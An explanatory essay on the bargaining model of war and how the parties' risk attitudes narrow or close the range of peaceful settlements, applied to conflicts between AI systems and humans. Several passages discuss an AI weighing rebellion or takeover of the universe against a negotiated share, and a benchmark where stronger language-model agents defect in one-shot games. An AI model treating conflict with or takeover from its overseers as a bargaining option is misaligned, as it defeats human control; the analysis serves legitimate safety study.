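# Risk attitudes of AI agents and the bargaining range before war

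## What is the bargaining range, and where does risk come into it?

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions of a disputed prize that both sides prefer to fighting over it. If two states quarrel over a province, and each would fight rather than take less than 45 percent of it, then every split that leaves both with more than 45 percent lies in the range. The term comes from the bargaining model of war, in which rivals can settle who gets what either by a deal or by force. Political scientists use the model to explain why wars happen, given how much they destroy. More recently, philosophers and AI safety researchers have applied it to conflicts in which at least one party is an AI system. The parties' attitudes to risk matter more in these conflicts than in conflicts between states.

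### The puzzle

The standard statement of the model is *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He asked why wars keep recurring even though they are costly. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thought both explanations were important but set them aside to ask whether war could break out between two states that each act as a single rational decision-maker and take full account of the costs.

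Fearon argued that a theory of war has to explain why the two sides fail to strike a deal. Many scholars had thought it enough to say that a state fights when it expects to gain more than it loses, which does not explain this. Suppose a war ends with one side holding two thirds of the territory. Both sides would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand and keeping the lives, money and buildings that the war consumed. Economists call an outcome inefficient when another would have been better for everyone. In this sense war is always inefficient in hindsight, even when the losses are small and even when the winner thinks the war was worth it. The only exception would be states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

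Both sides know in advance that they will lose something by fighting, so both have a reason to look for a settlement first. An explanation of war has to identify what stops them from finding one or agreeing to it. Fearon found that several familiar explanations don't do this. For example, the absence of a world government means that nobody will stop a state that wants to fight, but it does not by itself explain why a state would want to fight when a deal with smaller losses is available.

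### The model

The model has two states, A and B, and a prize that they can divide. A's share is x, which runs from 0 (B has everything) to 1 (A has everything), and B's share is 1 − x. War is a costly lottery in which A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A bears a cost c<sub>A</sub> and B bears a cost c<sub>B</sub>, both greater than zero.

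Suppose for now that both sides value a gamble at its average payoff. A's value for war is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c<sub>A</sub> = p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B's is 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. These values are their reservation shares, the smallest shares they would accept rather than fight. A prefers a deal to war when x is greater than p − c<sub>A</sub>. B prefers a deal when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as x being less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range is the set of deals both sides prefer to war, which is every x between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

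The bargaining range has a width of c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. This width does not depend on the balance of power, p, except near the ends of the scale, where the range has to stop at 0 or 1. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning, with costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, the range runs from 0.60 to 0.85. If A's chance falls to 40 percent, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.55, which is just as wide. A stronger side gets better terms, but a lopsided balance of power does not by itself narrow the range.

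In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100 and keep whatever split they agree on. Either can instead go to war, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than war. In terms of the first person's share, the two reservation points are $30 and $70, and the $40 between them equals the combined cost of fighting.

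Because the model sets the value of the whole prize at 1, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> measure the cost of war relative to what winning is worth to each side. If war costs each side $20, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each 0.2 for a $100 prize and 0.02 for a $1,000 prize, so the bargaining range covers 40 percent of the smaller prize but only 4 percent of the larger one. Fearon pointed out that c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> can also be large when neither state expects much damage, if the two have little to gain from beating each other. The range can therefore narrow because the costs of fighting fall, or because one side comes to value the prize far more while the physical damage stays the same.

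### Utility and attitudes to risk

People often do not value a gamble at its average payoff. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty, Risk Preference, and Expected Utility Theory*, Autor (2016) describes a coin flip that pays $10 million on heads and costs $9.8 million on tails. The flip is worth $100,000 on average, but a sensible person may well turn it down.

Economists describe such choices with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An agent has such a function if it can rank all gambles consistently and its rankings meet two further conditions. Small changes in the probabilities must not reverse a preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which of the two the agent prefers. The zero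 and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Fearon could assign a utility of 1 to the whole prize and 0 to getting nothing without loss of generality.

Autor compares three agents who face the same gamble, a coin flip that pays $2 or nothing, so the average payoff is $1. The agents differ only in how their utility grows with the number of dollars, w.

| Utility of w dollars | Expected utility of the flip | Certainty equivalent | Attitude to risk |
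|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 0.71 | $0.50 | risk-averse |
| w | 1 | $1.00 | risk-neutral |
| w² | 2 | $1.41 | risk-seeking |

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. A coin flip that pays $2 or nothing is worth $1 on average. For the agent with utility √w, the flip has an expected utility of half of √2, or about 0.71, which is also the utility of a sure 50 cents. This agent would therefore trade the flip for 51 cents. The agent with utility w² would not accept less than about $1.41 for it.

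In general, as MIT's *Attitudes Towards Risk* defines the terms, a risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. A gamble's certainty equivalent is therefore below its average for a risk-averse agent, equal to its average for a risk-neutral agent, and above its average for a risk-seeking agent. The utility curve is straight for a risk-neutral agent, convex for a risk-seeking agent, and concave for a risk-averse agent, to whom each extra dollar matters less than the last. Fearon cautioned that an attitude to risk is always an attitude to risk in a particular quantity, such as money or land. An agent can be risk-neutral in one quantity and risk-averse in another.

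War in the model is a gamble, so a side's reservation share is its certainty equivalent for war, the sure share it values as much as fighting, costs included. If war over the $100 is free, two risk-neutral people with even chances of winning each value it at $50. The range then shrinks to a single point, the even split, which neither of them prefers to fighting. If both people instead have the utility √w, an even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. Both now prefer any split that leaves each with more than $25 to war. Fearon made the general point that when both parties are risk-averse, deals that both prefer to war exist even if fighting costs nothing. In this example, risk aversion alone opens a range of $50, wider than the $40 range that costs of $20 each opened for the risk-neutral pair.

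### What the result rests on

Fearon proved that under three assumptions the bargaining range is never empty. The core of his proof is a deal that gives A a share equal to its chance of winning, x = p. Utility is scaled to 1 for the whole prize and 0 for nothing, so a straight utility curve runs along the diagonal and a concave one lies on or above it. A's utility from the share p is therefore at least p, which is more than the p − c<sub>A</sub> that A expects from war. By the same reasoning, B gets at least 1 − p from the deal, against 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> from war. Because both are strictly better off with this deal than with war, they also prefer some divisions on either side of it to war.

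One assumption is that some true probability p exists, though the parties need not know it. If each of the two people in the $100 example feels sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon answers that rational parties would realise they cannot both be right, and would know that some deal beats war for both of them even while they disagree about which deal that is.

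Fearon also assumed that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like, so that some workable division always falls inside the range. Two princes cannot share a throne, and a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But Fearon doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature. States can add money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, or concessions on other matters, and in principle they could draw lots.

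The remaining assumption is that neither side is risk-seeking over the prize. Roughly, each side must like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The proof needs this because a convex utility curve lies below the diagonal, so a risk-seeking A gets less than p in utility from the share p, and the proportional deal beats war only if the costs of fighting make up the shortfall. Fearon found the assumption plausible because state leaders normally wish to keep their territory and power, and he compared a leader who broke it to a compulsive gambler. That is a judgement about the people who run states, and the mathematics allows a rational agent to be risk-seeking.

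If a deal always exists, something must keep the parties from reaching it, and Fearon found two explanations convincing. The first is private information, meaning what one side knows about its strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Each side can gain from bluffing, so neither can simply ask the other and believe the answer, and a side that guesses wrong may demand more than its rival will concede. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. For instance, a rising power may be unable to commit to keeping today's terms once it is stronger, and its declining rival may then prefer to fight while it still has good odds.

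### Why AI agents reopen the matter of risk

Most of this applies easily to AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein used a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side values war at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which leaves a bargaining range from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein argued that AI systems and humans could still go to war because they would disagree about the odds, because AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps, and because they would lack the shared conventions that help human enemies keep a war limited. Valuing war as a probability times a quantity of resources assumes that both parties are risk-neutral. Goldstein did not consider whether an AI would be.

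Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* briefly lists risk-seeking, alongside spite, among several "conflict-prone preferences" that shrink the set of outcomes agents prefer to conflict. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better.) Such preferences could arise in training, for example if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents. Fearon ruled out risk-seeking by appealing to what human rulers usually want, so his reasoning hardly applies to an agent trained this way.

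Even a risk-neutral AI leaves a narrower bargaining range than a risk-averse one would. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for training AI systems to dislike risk, describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe if it tries. To keep it from rebelling, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything. In Fearon's terms, this AI has p = 0.5, no cost of fighting and a straight utility curve, so its reservation share equals its chance of winning. It just meets Fearon's assumption that each side is risk-neutral or risk-averse. Because the AI has no aversion to risk that would widen the range, any room for a deal comes from what humans would lose by fighting and from their own reluctance to gamble. If the AI were even slightly risk-seeking over the prize, its reservation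 share would rise above its chance of winning, and Fearon's proof would no longer guarantee that any deal exists.

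## How fast does the range shrink as the parties grow more willing to gamble?

The bargaining range shrinks steadily as the parties grow more willing to gamble. If both are risk-neutral, the range is as wide as their combined costs of war. So when war is costly and the parties agree on the odds, the range closes only if at least one of them is risk-seeking. How risk-seeking they must be depends on the size of the costs, the odds, and whether the costs fall mainly on the winner or the loser.

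### The width for any utility function

A's reservation share is the share of the prize whose utility equals A's value for war, p − c<sub>A</sub>. Finding it means reading the utility curve backwards, from a height on the curve to the share below it. Mathematicians call this inverting the function and write it u<sup>−1</sup>. The two reservation shares are

s<sub>A</sub> = u<sub>A</sub><sup>−1</sup>(p − c<sub>A</sub>) and s<sub>B</sub> = u<sub>B</sub><sup>−1</sup>(1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>).

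If war is worth nothing or less than nothing to a side, its reservation share is zero. In terms of A's share, the range runs from s<sub>A</sub> to 1 − s<sub>B</sub>, so

width = 1 − s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>.

If the two reservation shares add up to 1 or more, no split leaves both sides better off than war.

For two risk-neutral parties, the formula gives c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, as before. A risk-averse party's curve reaches any given height at a smaller share, which lowers its reservation share and widens the range. With the odds and costs held fixed, a risk-neutral pair therefore has the narrowest range of any pair without a risk-seeker. In Skaperdas's (1991) *Conflict and attitudes toward risk*, war is wasteful only because of risk aversion.

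Suppose both sides have the utility function u(x) = x<sup>r</sup>. A side is risk-averse if r is below 1, risk-neutral if r equals 1 and risk-seeking if r is above 1. If war has utility v for a side, its reservation share is v<sup>1/r</sup>. The table assumes even odds and a cost of 0.1 in utility for each side, so war has a utility of 0.4 for both. To illustrate each exponent, the second column shows the sure sum that an agent with that exponent values as much as a 50% chance of winning $100.

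| r | Sure sum worth as much as an even chance of $100 | Reservation share of each side | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $25 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | $42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 1 | $50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | $53 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | $56 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 1.3 | $59 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | $63 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 | $71 | 0.63 | none |

Just above risk neutrality, each increase of 0.1 in r narrows the range by about 0.07, roughly a third of its width for a risk-neutral pair. The range closes at about r = 1.32, where half the prize is worth as much as war (0.5<sup>1.32</sup> ≈ 0.4). In general, two identical parties with even odds have a range if and only if each prefers half the prize to fighting.

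An agent with r = 1.32 would turn down $58 to keep an even chance of winning $100, but would accept $60. That preference is unusual, but much milder than that of the compulsive gambler to whom Fearon compared a risk-seeking leader. When the costs of war are fairly low, a mild taste for gambling is enough to leave no split that both parties would accept.

Mesterton-Gibbons gives a similar example in the lecture *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, using the same power form but different odds and costs. The first nation wins with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5, and war costs each of them 1/5. The lecture's diagrams show a range when both nations have r = 0.5, 1 or 1.5, but none when both have r = 2. The formula gives a range of 0.34 to 0.46 for the first nation's share when r = 1.5. When r = 2, the first nation would accept no less than 0.45, but the second would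 concede at most 0.37. The range disappears at about r = 1.77, a higher value than in the table, mainly because war costs twice as much.

The width of the range also depends on the odds of winning, unless the parties are risk-neutral. With the costs from the table but an 80 percent chance that A wins, the range for a pair with r = 1.2 is 0.11 wide instead of 0.07, and it stays open until r reaches about 1.49. For a risk-averse pair with r = 0.5, the same change narrows the range from 0.68 to 0.50. Attitudes to risk have less effect in both cases because a lopsided war is less of a gamble than an even one.

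A winner-take-all war is also the largest gamble that the prize allows. Fearon credited the idea of a bargaining range to Morrow's *A Continuous-Outcome Expected Utility Theory of War* (1985), which extended an earlier theory of war to a continuum of outcomes. Including partial victories can make a deal possible again. If the winner gets three quarters of the prize and the loser gets one quarter, war is worth 0.5 × 0.75² + 0.5 × 0.25² − 0.1 ≈ 0.21 to a side with r = 2 and a cost of 0.1, which gives a reservation share of 0.46. Two such sides have a narrow bargaining range, from 0.46 to 0.54, but they have none when the winner takes everything.

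### When the two sides differ

If only one side likes to gamble, the other side's caution can offset the effect on the range. The next table varies each side's exponent separately, with even odds and costs of 0.1 as before.

| A's r | B's r | Range, in A's share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | none | – |
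| 2 | 2 | none | – |

When A has r = 2 and B has r = 0.5, the range is about as wide as for two risk-neutral parties, but it is shifted in A's favor. Every deal in it gives A more than 63 percent of the prize, even though A would win a war only half the time. B still prefers these deals to war because it would settle for anything above 16 percent.

This A and a risk-neutral B have no deal available, because A holds out for 63 percent and B concedes at most 60. B has to be more cautious, with an exponent below about 0.92, before any deal exists. If B's exponent is 0.5, A's can rise to about 5.3 before the range closes, and the last deals to disappear leave B with only about 16 percent. A dispute between a risk-neutral AI and cautious humans would resemble the pair with exponents of 1 and 0.5. That pair has a wide range of possible deals, but most of them give the AI more than half.

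The range does not determine which deal the parties will reach. One standard prediction, from the mathematician John Nash, is that they will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains in utility over war. This gives two identical parties with even odds half the prize each, and gives A about 75 percent when A has r = 2 and B has r = 0.5.

In Nash's model with riskless outcomes, a party does not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, found that a party can lose from this when the bargainers have incomplete information about each other, and that a bargainer may even gain from seeming more risk-averse than it is. So the limits of the range are more certain than any prediction of where in it the parties will settle.

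The limits depend on the odds of winning, which the model takes as given. In real conflicts the odds depend partly on what each side spends on fighting. *Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) shows that the more timid contestant always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where contestants' possible losses are capped, but that the result is ambiguous without that cap. If B's caution led it to prepare more thoroughly and raised its chance of winning to 60 percent, the range for exponents of 2 and 0.5 would run from 0.55 to 0.75 instead of from 0.63 to 0.84. B's terms would improve considerably, though A would still get more than half.

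B may also be unable to tell why A is asking for so much. A demand for 63 percent could come from a side with r = 2 that knows the odds are even, or from a risk-neutral side that puts its chance of winning at 73 percent. Dickinson argues in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that in disputes such as lawsuits and strikes, the smallest settlement a risk-seeking bargainer will accept looks the same as that of a risk-neutral optimist. Evidence about the balance of power could persuade the optimist to ask for less, but it would not change the demand of a risk-seeking side that already knows the odds.

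### Costs in utility and costs as a destroyed prize

So far the cost of war has been a fixed amount of utility. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumed that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, as Goldstein later did for AI. The winner then gets 1 − d and the loser nothing, so war is worth p × u(1 − d) to A. With power utility, the reservation shares are (1 − d)p<sup>1/r</sup> for A and (1 − d)(1 − p)<sup>1/r</sup> for B, and

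width = 1 − (1 − d) × [p<sup>1/r</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>1/r</sup>].

For risk-neutral parties the width is d, so at even odds a war that destroys a fifth of the prize gives them the same range as costs of 0.1 in utility. The ranges differ for other parties. When both sides have r = 0.5, the range is 0.60 with the destructive war and 0.68 with the utility costs. When both have r = 1.2, it is 0.10 with the destructive war and 0.07 with the utility costs. The range closes at about r = 1.47 and r = 1.32, respectively.

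The thresholds differ because destruction takes away the top fifth of the winner's prize, and agents value that fifth differently. A risk-seeker's utility curve is steepest at the top, so the last fifth of the prize is worth more to it than any other fifth. With even odds, the destruction lowers the value of war by 0.10 for a risk-neutral side, by 0.14 for a side with r = 1.5, and by only 0.05 for a side with r = 0.5. As a side becomes more risk-seeking, it finds the gamble of war more attractive but also loses more utility from the destruction, which partly offsets the added attraction in a way that a fixed cost in utility does not.

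The gap between the two versions widens as war becomes more costly. The table below compares them for identical sides with even odds of winning. The costs in each row are matched so that two risk-neutral sides would have the same range in both versions.

| Width for a risk-neutral pair | Range closes at: fixed cost in utility | Range closes at: destroyed prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | r = 1.03 | r = 1.03 |
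| 0.10 | r = 1.15 | r = 1.18 |
| 0.20 | r = 1.32 | r = 1.47 |
| 0.40 | r = 1.74 | r = 3.80 |
| 0.60 | r = 2.32 | never |

If war destroys half the prize or more, the range stays open however willing the parties are to gamble. Even a side certain to win would get at most half the original prize, so it has no reason to hold out for more, and the two reservation shares cannot add up to more than the whole. At the other end of the table, where war destroys very little, the two versions agree, and a party needs to be only slightly risk-seeking to rule out every split.

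The costs could instead fall on the loser. In Skaperdas's *Bargaining versus Fighting* (2006), each side pays an extra cost C if it fights and loses. A risk-neutral side then accepts any share of at least p − (1 − p)C/T, where T is the value of the prize. With even odds and C equal to a fifth of T, the minimum share is again 0.40.

Suppose each side owns other resources worth a fifth of the prize, forfeits them if it loses, and has power utility over everything it ends up with. The range now closes at about r = 1.29. The prospect of losing these resources does little to deter a risk-seeker, because the loss falls at the bottom of its utility curve, where the curve is flattest.

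The right version depends on the war. Modeling the costs as destruction of the prize suits a war over cities or factories that the fighting will wreck, while assigning them to the loser suits a war whose main danger is punishment after defeat. An estimate of how risk-seeking a party must be to refuse every split therefore means little unless it specifies who bears the costs.

### What a single exponent leaves out

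The power form gives each party one attitude to risk over the whole prize, but people's attitudes may vary with the size of their share. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which, for certain conflicts, presidential approval depended on whether a division seemed fair. In such conflicts, a leader who wants to maximise approval prefers an equitable division and is risk-seeking over shares below it.

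A party that is risk-seeking over part of the prize can still have a reason to settle. Suppose half the prize has a utility of 0.9 and, below half, utility grows with the square of the share. If war is worth 0.4, the reservation share is one third. Two such sides have a bargaining range from 0.33 to 0.67, which is wider than that of a risk-neutral pair, even though both are risk-seeking below an even split. The range closes only if every possible division leaves at least one side preferring war, and being risk-seeking over part of the prize does not guarantee that.

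The curve can also come from the way a resource produces output, without any feeling about risk. Skaperdas pointed out that if the contested resource is land, and each extra acre adds less to output than the last, a side that cares only about its average output will act as if it were risk-averse over land. If each extra unit of a resource instead adds more than the last, a side that is risk-neutral about output will gamble over the resource. An agent's attitude to risk over the prize therefore depends on both its goal and the technology that turns the prize into what it wants.

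Skaperdas also noted that the width of the range depends on what each side already owns. Consider an agent whose utility is the square root of its total resources. If it owns nothing else, it values an even chance of the prize at 25 percent of the prize. If it already owns ten times the prize, it values the same chance at about 49 percent, so it is almost risk-neutral over this dispute. This is because a stake that is small relative to the agent's wealth covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of its utility curve.

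A threshold for risk-seeking also appears in models that do not use a utility curve. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) values war by an expectile, a kind of average that can give extra weight to outcomes above or below it. The weights depend on a number α between 0 and 1, which is below one half for risk-averse groups and above one half for risk-seeking ones. The paper proves that when resources are sufficiently unequal, there is a threshold α* above one half, and a group starts a conflict if its α is above α* and keeps the peace if its α is below it. War in this case probably leaves the group with less than it has now, and a cautious group gives that outcome more weight. A slightly risk-seeking group may therefore still keep the peace, as it may when dividing a prize, although the two decisions differ.

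O'Neill's *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998) raises a more basic objection. A utility curve can be called concave or convex only if equal steps along the horizontal axis represent equal amounts of something. Dollars and acres meet this condition, but a typical foreign policy decision involves several aims with no common measure. O'Neill therefore concluded that many statements about the risk aversion of states are meaningless. Even where a measure exists, the choice of measure matters, as Fearon cautioned. In O'Neill's example, the same choices make an investor risk-seeking over the interest rate on a deposit and risk-averse over the money the deposit earns.

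This objection applies to the widths in the tables, which would change if the parties measured their shares of a territory by population instead of by area. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether a range exists, because if both sides prefer a particular border to war, they prefer it however the land on each side is measured.

*Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war* (Tarar 2022) describes the usual view among game theorists that risk-seeking strong enough to eliminate the range leads to war even when neither side has private information. Powell, by contrast, held that a range exists even for risk-seeking states, because fighting is costly. The calculations above count only sure divisions of the prize, so where they show no range, any agreement that both sides prefer to war would have to take another form.

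## If no split will do, can a peaceful lottery take the place of war?

Two risk-seeking parties who reject every sure split would both still prefer a peaceful lottery for the whole prize to a war with the same odds, because the lottery offers the same gamble without the losses that fighting causes. But the loser of the lottery can still go to war. So if the parties agree on the odds, risk-seeking leads to war only when they also cannot commit to accepting the result.

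### Which draws both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B agree to a draw that gives A the whole prize with probability q and otherwise gives it to B. Since the whole prize has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the draw is worth q to A and 1 − q to B. Both prefer it to war if q > p − c<sub>A</sub> and 1 − q > 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, which together give

p − c<sub>A</sub> < q < p + c<sub>B</sub>.

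In the model, draws have the same limits as splits between risk-neutral parties, but the limits on draws hold whatever the parties' attitudes to risk. Each party wins either the whole prize or nothing, so the shape of its utility curve between those two outcomes makes no difference.

If two sides each have r = 2, even odds of winning a war and war costs of 0.1, no split will satisfy both, because each would demand more than 63 percent. Both would accept any lottery for the whole prize in which one side's chance of winning, q, is between 0.4 and 0.6.

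| Outcome | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 63 percent for A, 37 percent for B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| War | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Draw that A wins 45 percent of the time | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Fair draw | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This pair would choose a lottery over a split even if war were impossible. To each side, a share x of the prize has utility x², while a chance x of the whole prize has the higher utility x.

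The result also holds for other kinds of cost. A draw with the same odds as war leaves each side at least as well off as war would, whether it wins or loses. If an even-odds war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to a side with r = 2, so two such sides would accept any draw with q between 0.32 and 0.68. A risk-neutral pair would accept only draws with q between 0.4 and 0.6. Risk-seeking widens the range of acceptable draws here because the war destroys the part of the prize that risk-seekers value most.

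Powell made the general point in 2006 that all the states would do better with a costless lottery that gives them the same chances as war. He credited Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument covers risk-seeking states, which Fearon's own proof had excluded.

A lottery does not help if the parties disagree too much about the odds of winning a war. If A puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and B puts A's chance at 40 percent, A wants a lottery that gives it more than a 60 percent chance, and B wants one that gives A less than 50 percent.

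### Holding the loser to the result

The loser of a fair draw gets nothing but can still fight a war worth 0.4 to it, and it will fight unless something prevents it. Both sides can foresee this, so an unenforced draw is worth no more to them than war.

Giving the loser a share of the prize does not solve the problem, because every draw still ends in some division of it. If no division satisfies both sides, at least one will want to fight once it knows the result, as long as the draw has not changed the odds or costs of war. This explains why Fearon and Powell could disagree about whether risk-seeking closes the bargaining range. Fearon counted only sure divisions, which both sides still prefer to war once they are in force. Powell also counted agreements that both sides prefer to war beforehand but that one side will later want to break.

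War often enforces its own result by disarming the loser. In Powell's model the winner eliminates the loser, so nobody remains to dispute the outcome. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing theories of war as a commitment problem did not explain how fighting resolves the problem. Powell's assumption answers this objection only for wars that eliminate the loser. A loser that kept its army would have as much reason to reject the result of a war as the result of a lottery.

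The parties could imitate war by transferring the loser's weapons to the winner along with the prize. In the example, the loser would accept getting nothing if its chance of winning a war fell from 50 percent to below 10 percent, because it would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting. But a party that has just lost the draw would rather fight than hand over its weapons, so both sides would have to give them up before the draw.

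The sides could also deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if they fight. If the deposit is all the loser has left, it must at least equal the loser's reservation share. That share is 40 percent of the prize for a risk-neutral side and 63 percent for a side with r = 2.

Repeated draws are easier to enforce. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently avoided internal wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. A family that loses one contract may win the next, which gives it a reason to keep the system going. Suppose the two sides in the example hold a fair draw every year for a new prize, and any refusal to concede would lead to a war over every later prize. A loser that concedes gets nothing this year and can expect 0.5 in each later year, while a loser that fights can expect 0.4 every year. Conceding is better if the loser values a payoff next year at more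 than 80 percent of the same payoff today. When a single war would decide everything, there are no later draws to give the loser this incentive.

### Indivisible prizes

Powell developed the lottery argument for prizes that the parties cannot divide. Fearon had accepted that indivisibility could in principle explain war. Powell replied that war is a wasteful way of allocating an indivisible prize. If A would win with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of a territory's value, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Awarding the territory at random with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more for both.

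Powell compared a peaceful lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute save the cost of a trial if an arbitrator gives them about the same chances as a court, but arbitration does little good if the loser can go to court anyway. He concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. States fight over a prize they cannot divide because they cannot bind themselves to a peaceful way of awarding it.

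The same reasoning applies to risk-seeking. An indivisible prize has no intermediate splits, and when the parties are sufficiently risk-seeking, at least one side rejects any given split. Either way, peace depends on a lottery whose loser will want to back out. Unlike the commitment problem that leads a declining state to attack a rising one, this problem can arise even if the balance of power stays the same, because the loser of the lottery is tempted to fight at the original odds.

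Risk attitudes still matter because they determine how much enforcement peace requires. Two evenly matched risk-neutral parties can choose an even split that neither wants to break, but any agreement the pair with r = 2 can choose will leave one of them wanting to break it.

The parties also need to be able to hold a draw. Clifton lists an inability to randomise as a separate cause of conflict over indivisible prizes. Neither side should be able to rig the draw, and the public has to tolerate it. Fearon doubted that the rivals for the Spanish throne could even have taken turns, say three years for the Habsburg candidate and one for the Hohenzollern, because alternating kings would have violated too many domestic conventions.

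### Coin flips between rivals in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people will settle a contest by flipping a coin. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, had 180 students compete in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency, over 30 rounds. Each player could spend up to 100 francs to raise their chance of winning, and did not get the money back. In half the sessions, a pair could instead agree to a binding flip of a fair coin.

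One player in each pair was stronger because each franc they spent counted for 1.5 or 4 times as much as their opponent's. The table shows what each player could expect to earn by fighting and which draws two risk-neutral players would therefore both prefer.

| Advantage of the stronger player | Expected earnings from fighting (stronger, weaker) | Acceptable chance of winning for the stronger player | Predicted conflict with a fair coin | Observed conflict |
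|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 36, 16 | 36% to 84% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 times | 64, 4 | 64% to 96% | 100% | 63% |

A fair coin lies inside the bargaining range for the nearly equal pair and outside it for the unequal pair. Conflict was indeed more common between unequal players, but by much less than predicted. Kimbrough and colleagues pointed out that when fighting is costly, some weighted coin would always be acceptable to both players, but they tested only a fair one. Even so, pairs with the coin available kept about 76 of every 100 francs after their spending, compared with 45 for nearly equal players and 55 for unequal players without it.

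The player who chose to fight was usually the stronger one. In the nearly equal pairs, this player gave up only 14 francs on average by fighting, which may have been too little to prevent mistakes. Enforcement also failed to produce universal agreement in a related experiment, where Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2012) let one player offer the other a payment to avoid a conflict. Thirty percent of responders rejected offers that would have been binding.

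In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) studied the loser's temptation to fight. They had 198 students compete for 100 francs in equally matched pairs that stayed together for 30 rounds. A coin flip could decide who got the money, but either player could reject the result and fight. Fighting was worth 25 francs on average, so standard theory predicts that the loser will always reject a result that leaves them with nothing. In one version, the coin was flipped for every pair. In the others, it was flipped only if both players chose it, either for free or for 5 francs each.

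| Version | Coin flipped | Losers who accepted the result | Conflict avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip imposed | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Flip chosen, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Flip chosen, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers conceded without any enforcement. They did so most often when both players had paid for the flip, which Kimbrough and colleagues interpreted as a signal of willingness to cooperate. But few pairs paid, so this version also had the most conflict overall.

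The results are encouraging for small, repeated disputes, but they are weaker evidence about a single war in which everything is at stake. Each round's prize was worth only a dollar, and a loser who conceded could hope that the opponent would do the same next time.

AI agents might also be less cooperative than students. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of language-model agents, stronger reasoners were quicker to defect in games played only once. The loser of a single draw for the whole prize is in a similar position.

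### Commitment devices open to AI agents

AI agents may not need to trust each other to honor a lottery, because they could bind themselves in ways that states cannot. For example, an agent could let a rival read the program that will make its decisions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A's program could concede after losing a draw, provided that B's program would do the same. If both sides know that these programs will control what they do, neither can back out. Clifton similarly suggests that advanced AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them.

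Such arrangements have been fragile. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early theoretical solutions required exact code matching, so a harmless difference between two programs could prevent cooperation. In a 2013 tournament, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, analysing an opponent's code worked so poorly that the top finishers ignored it. Language models can now write and analyse these programs, so that tournament is weak evidence about current abilities.

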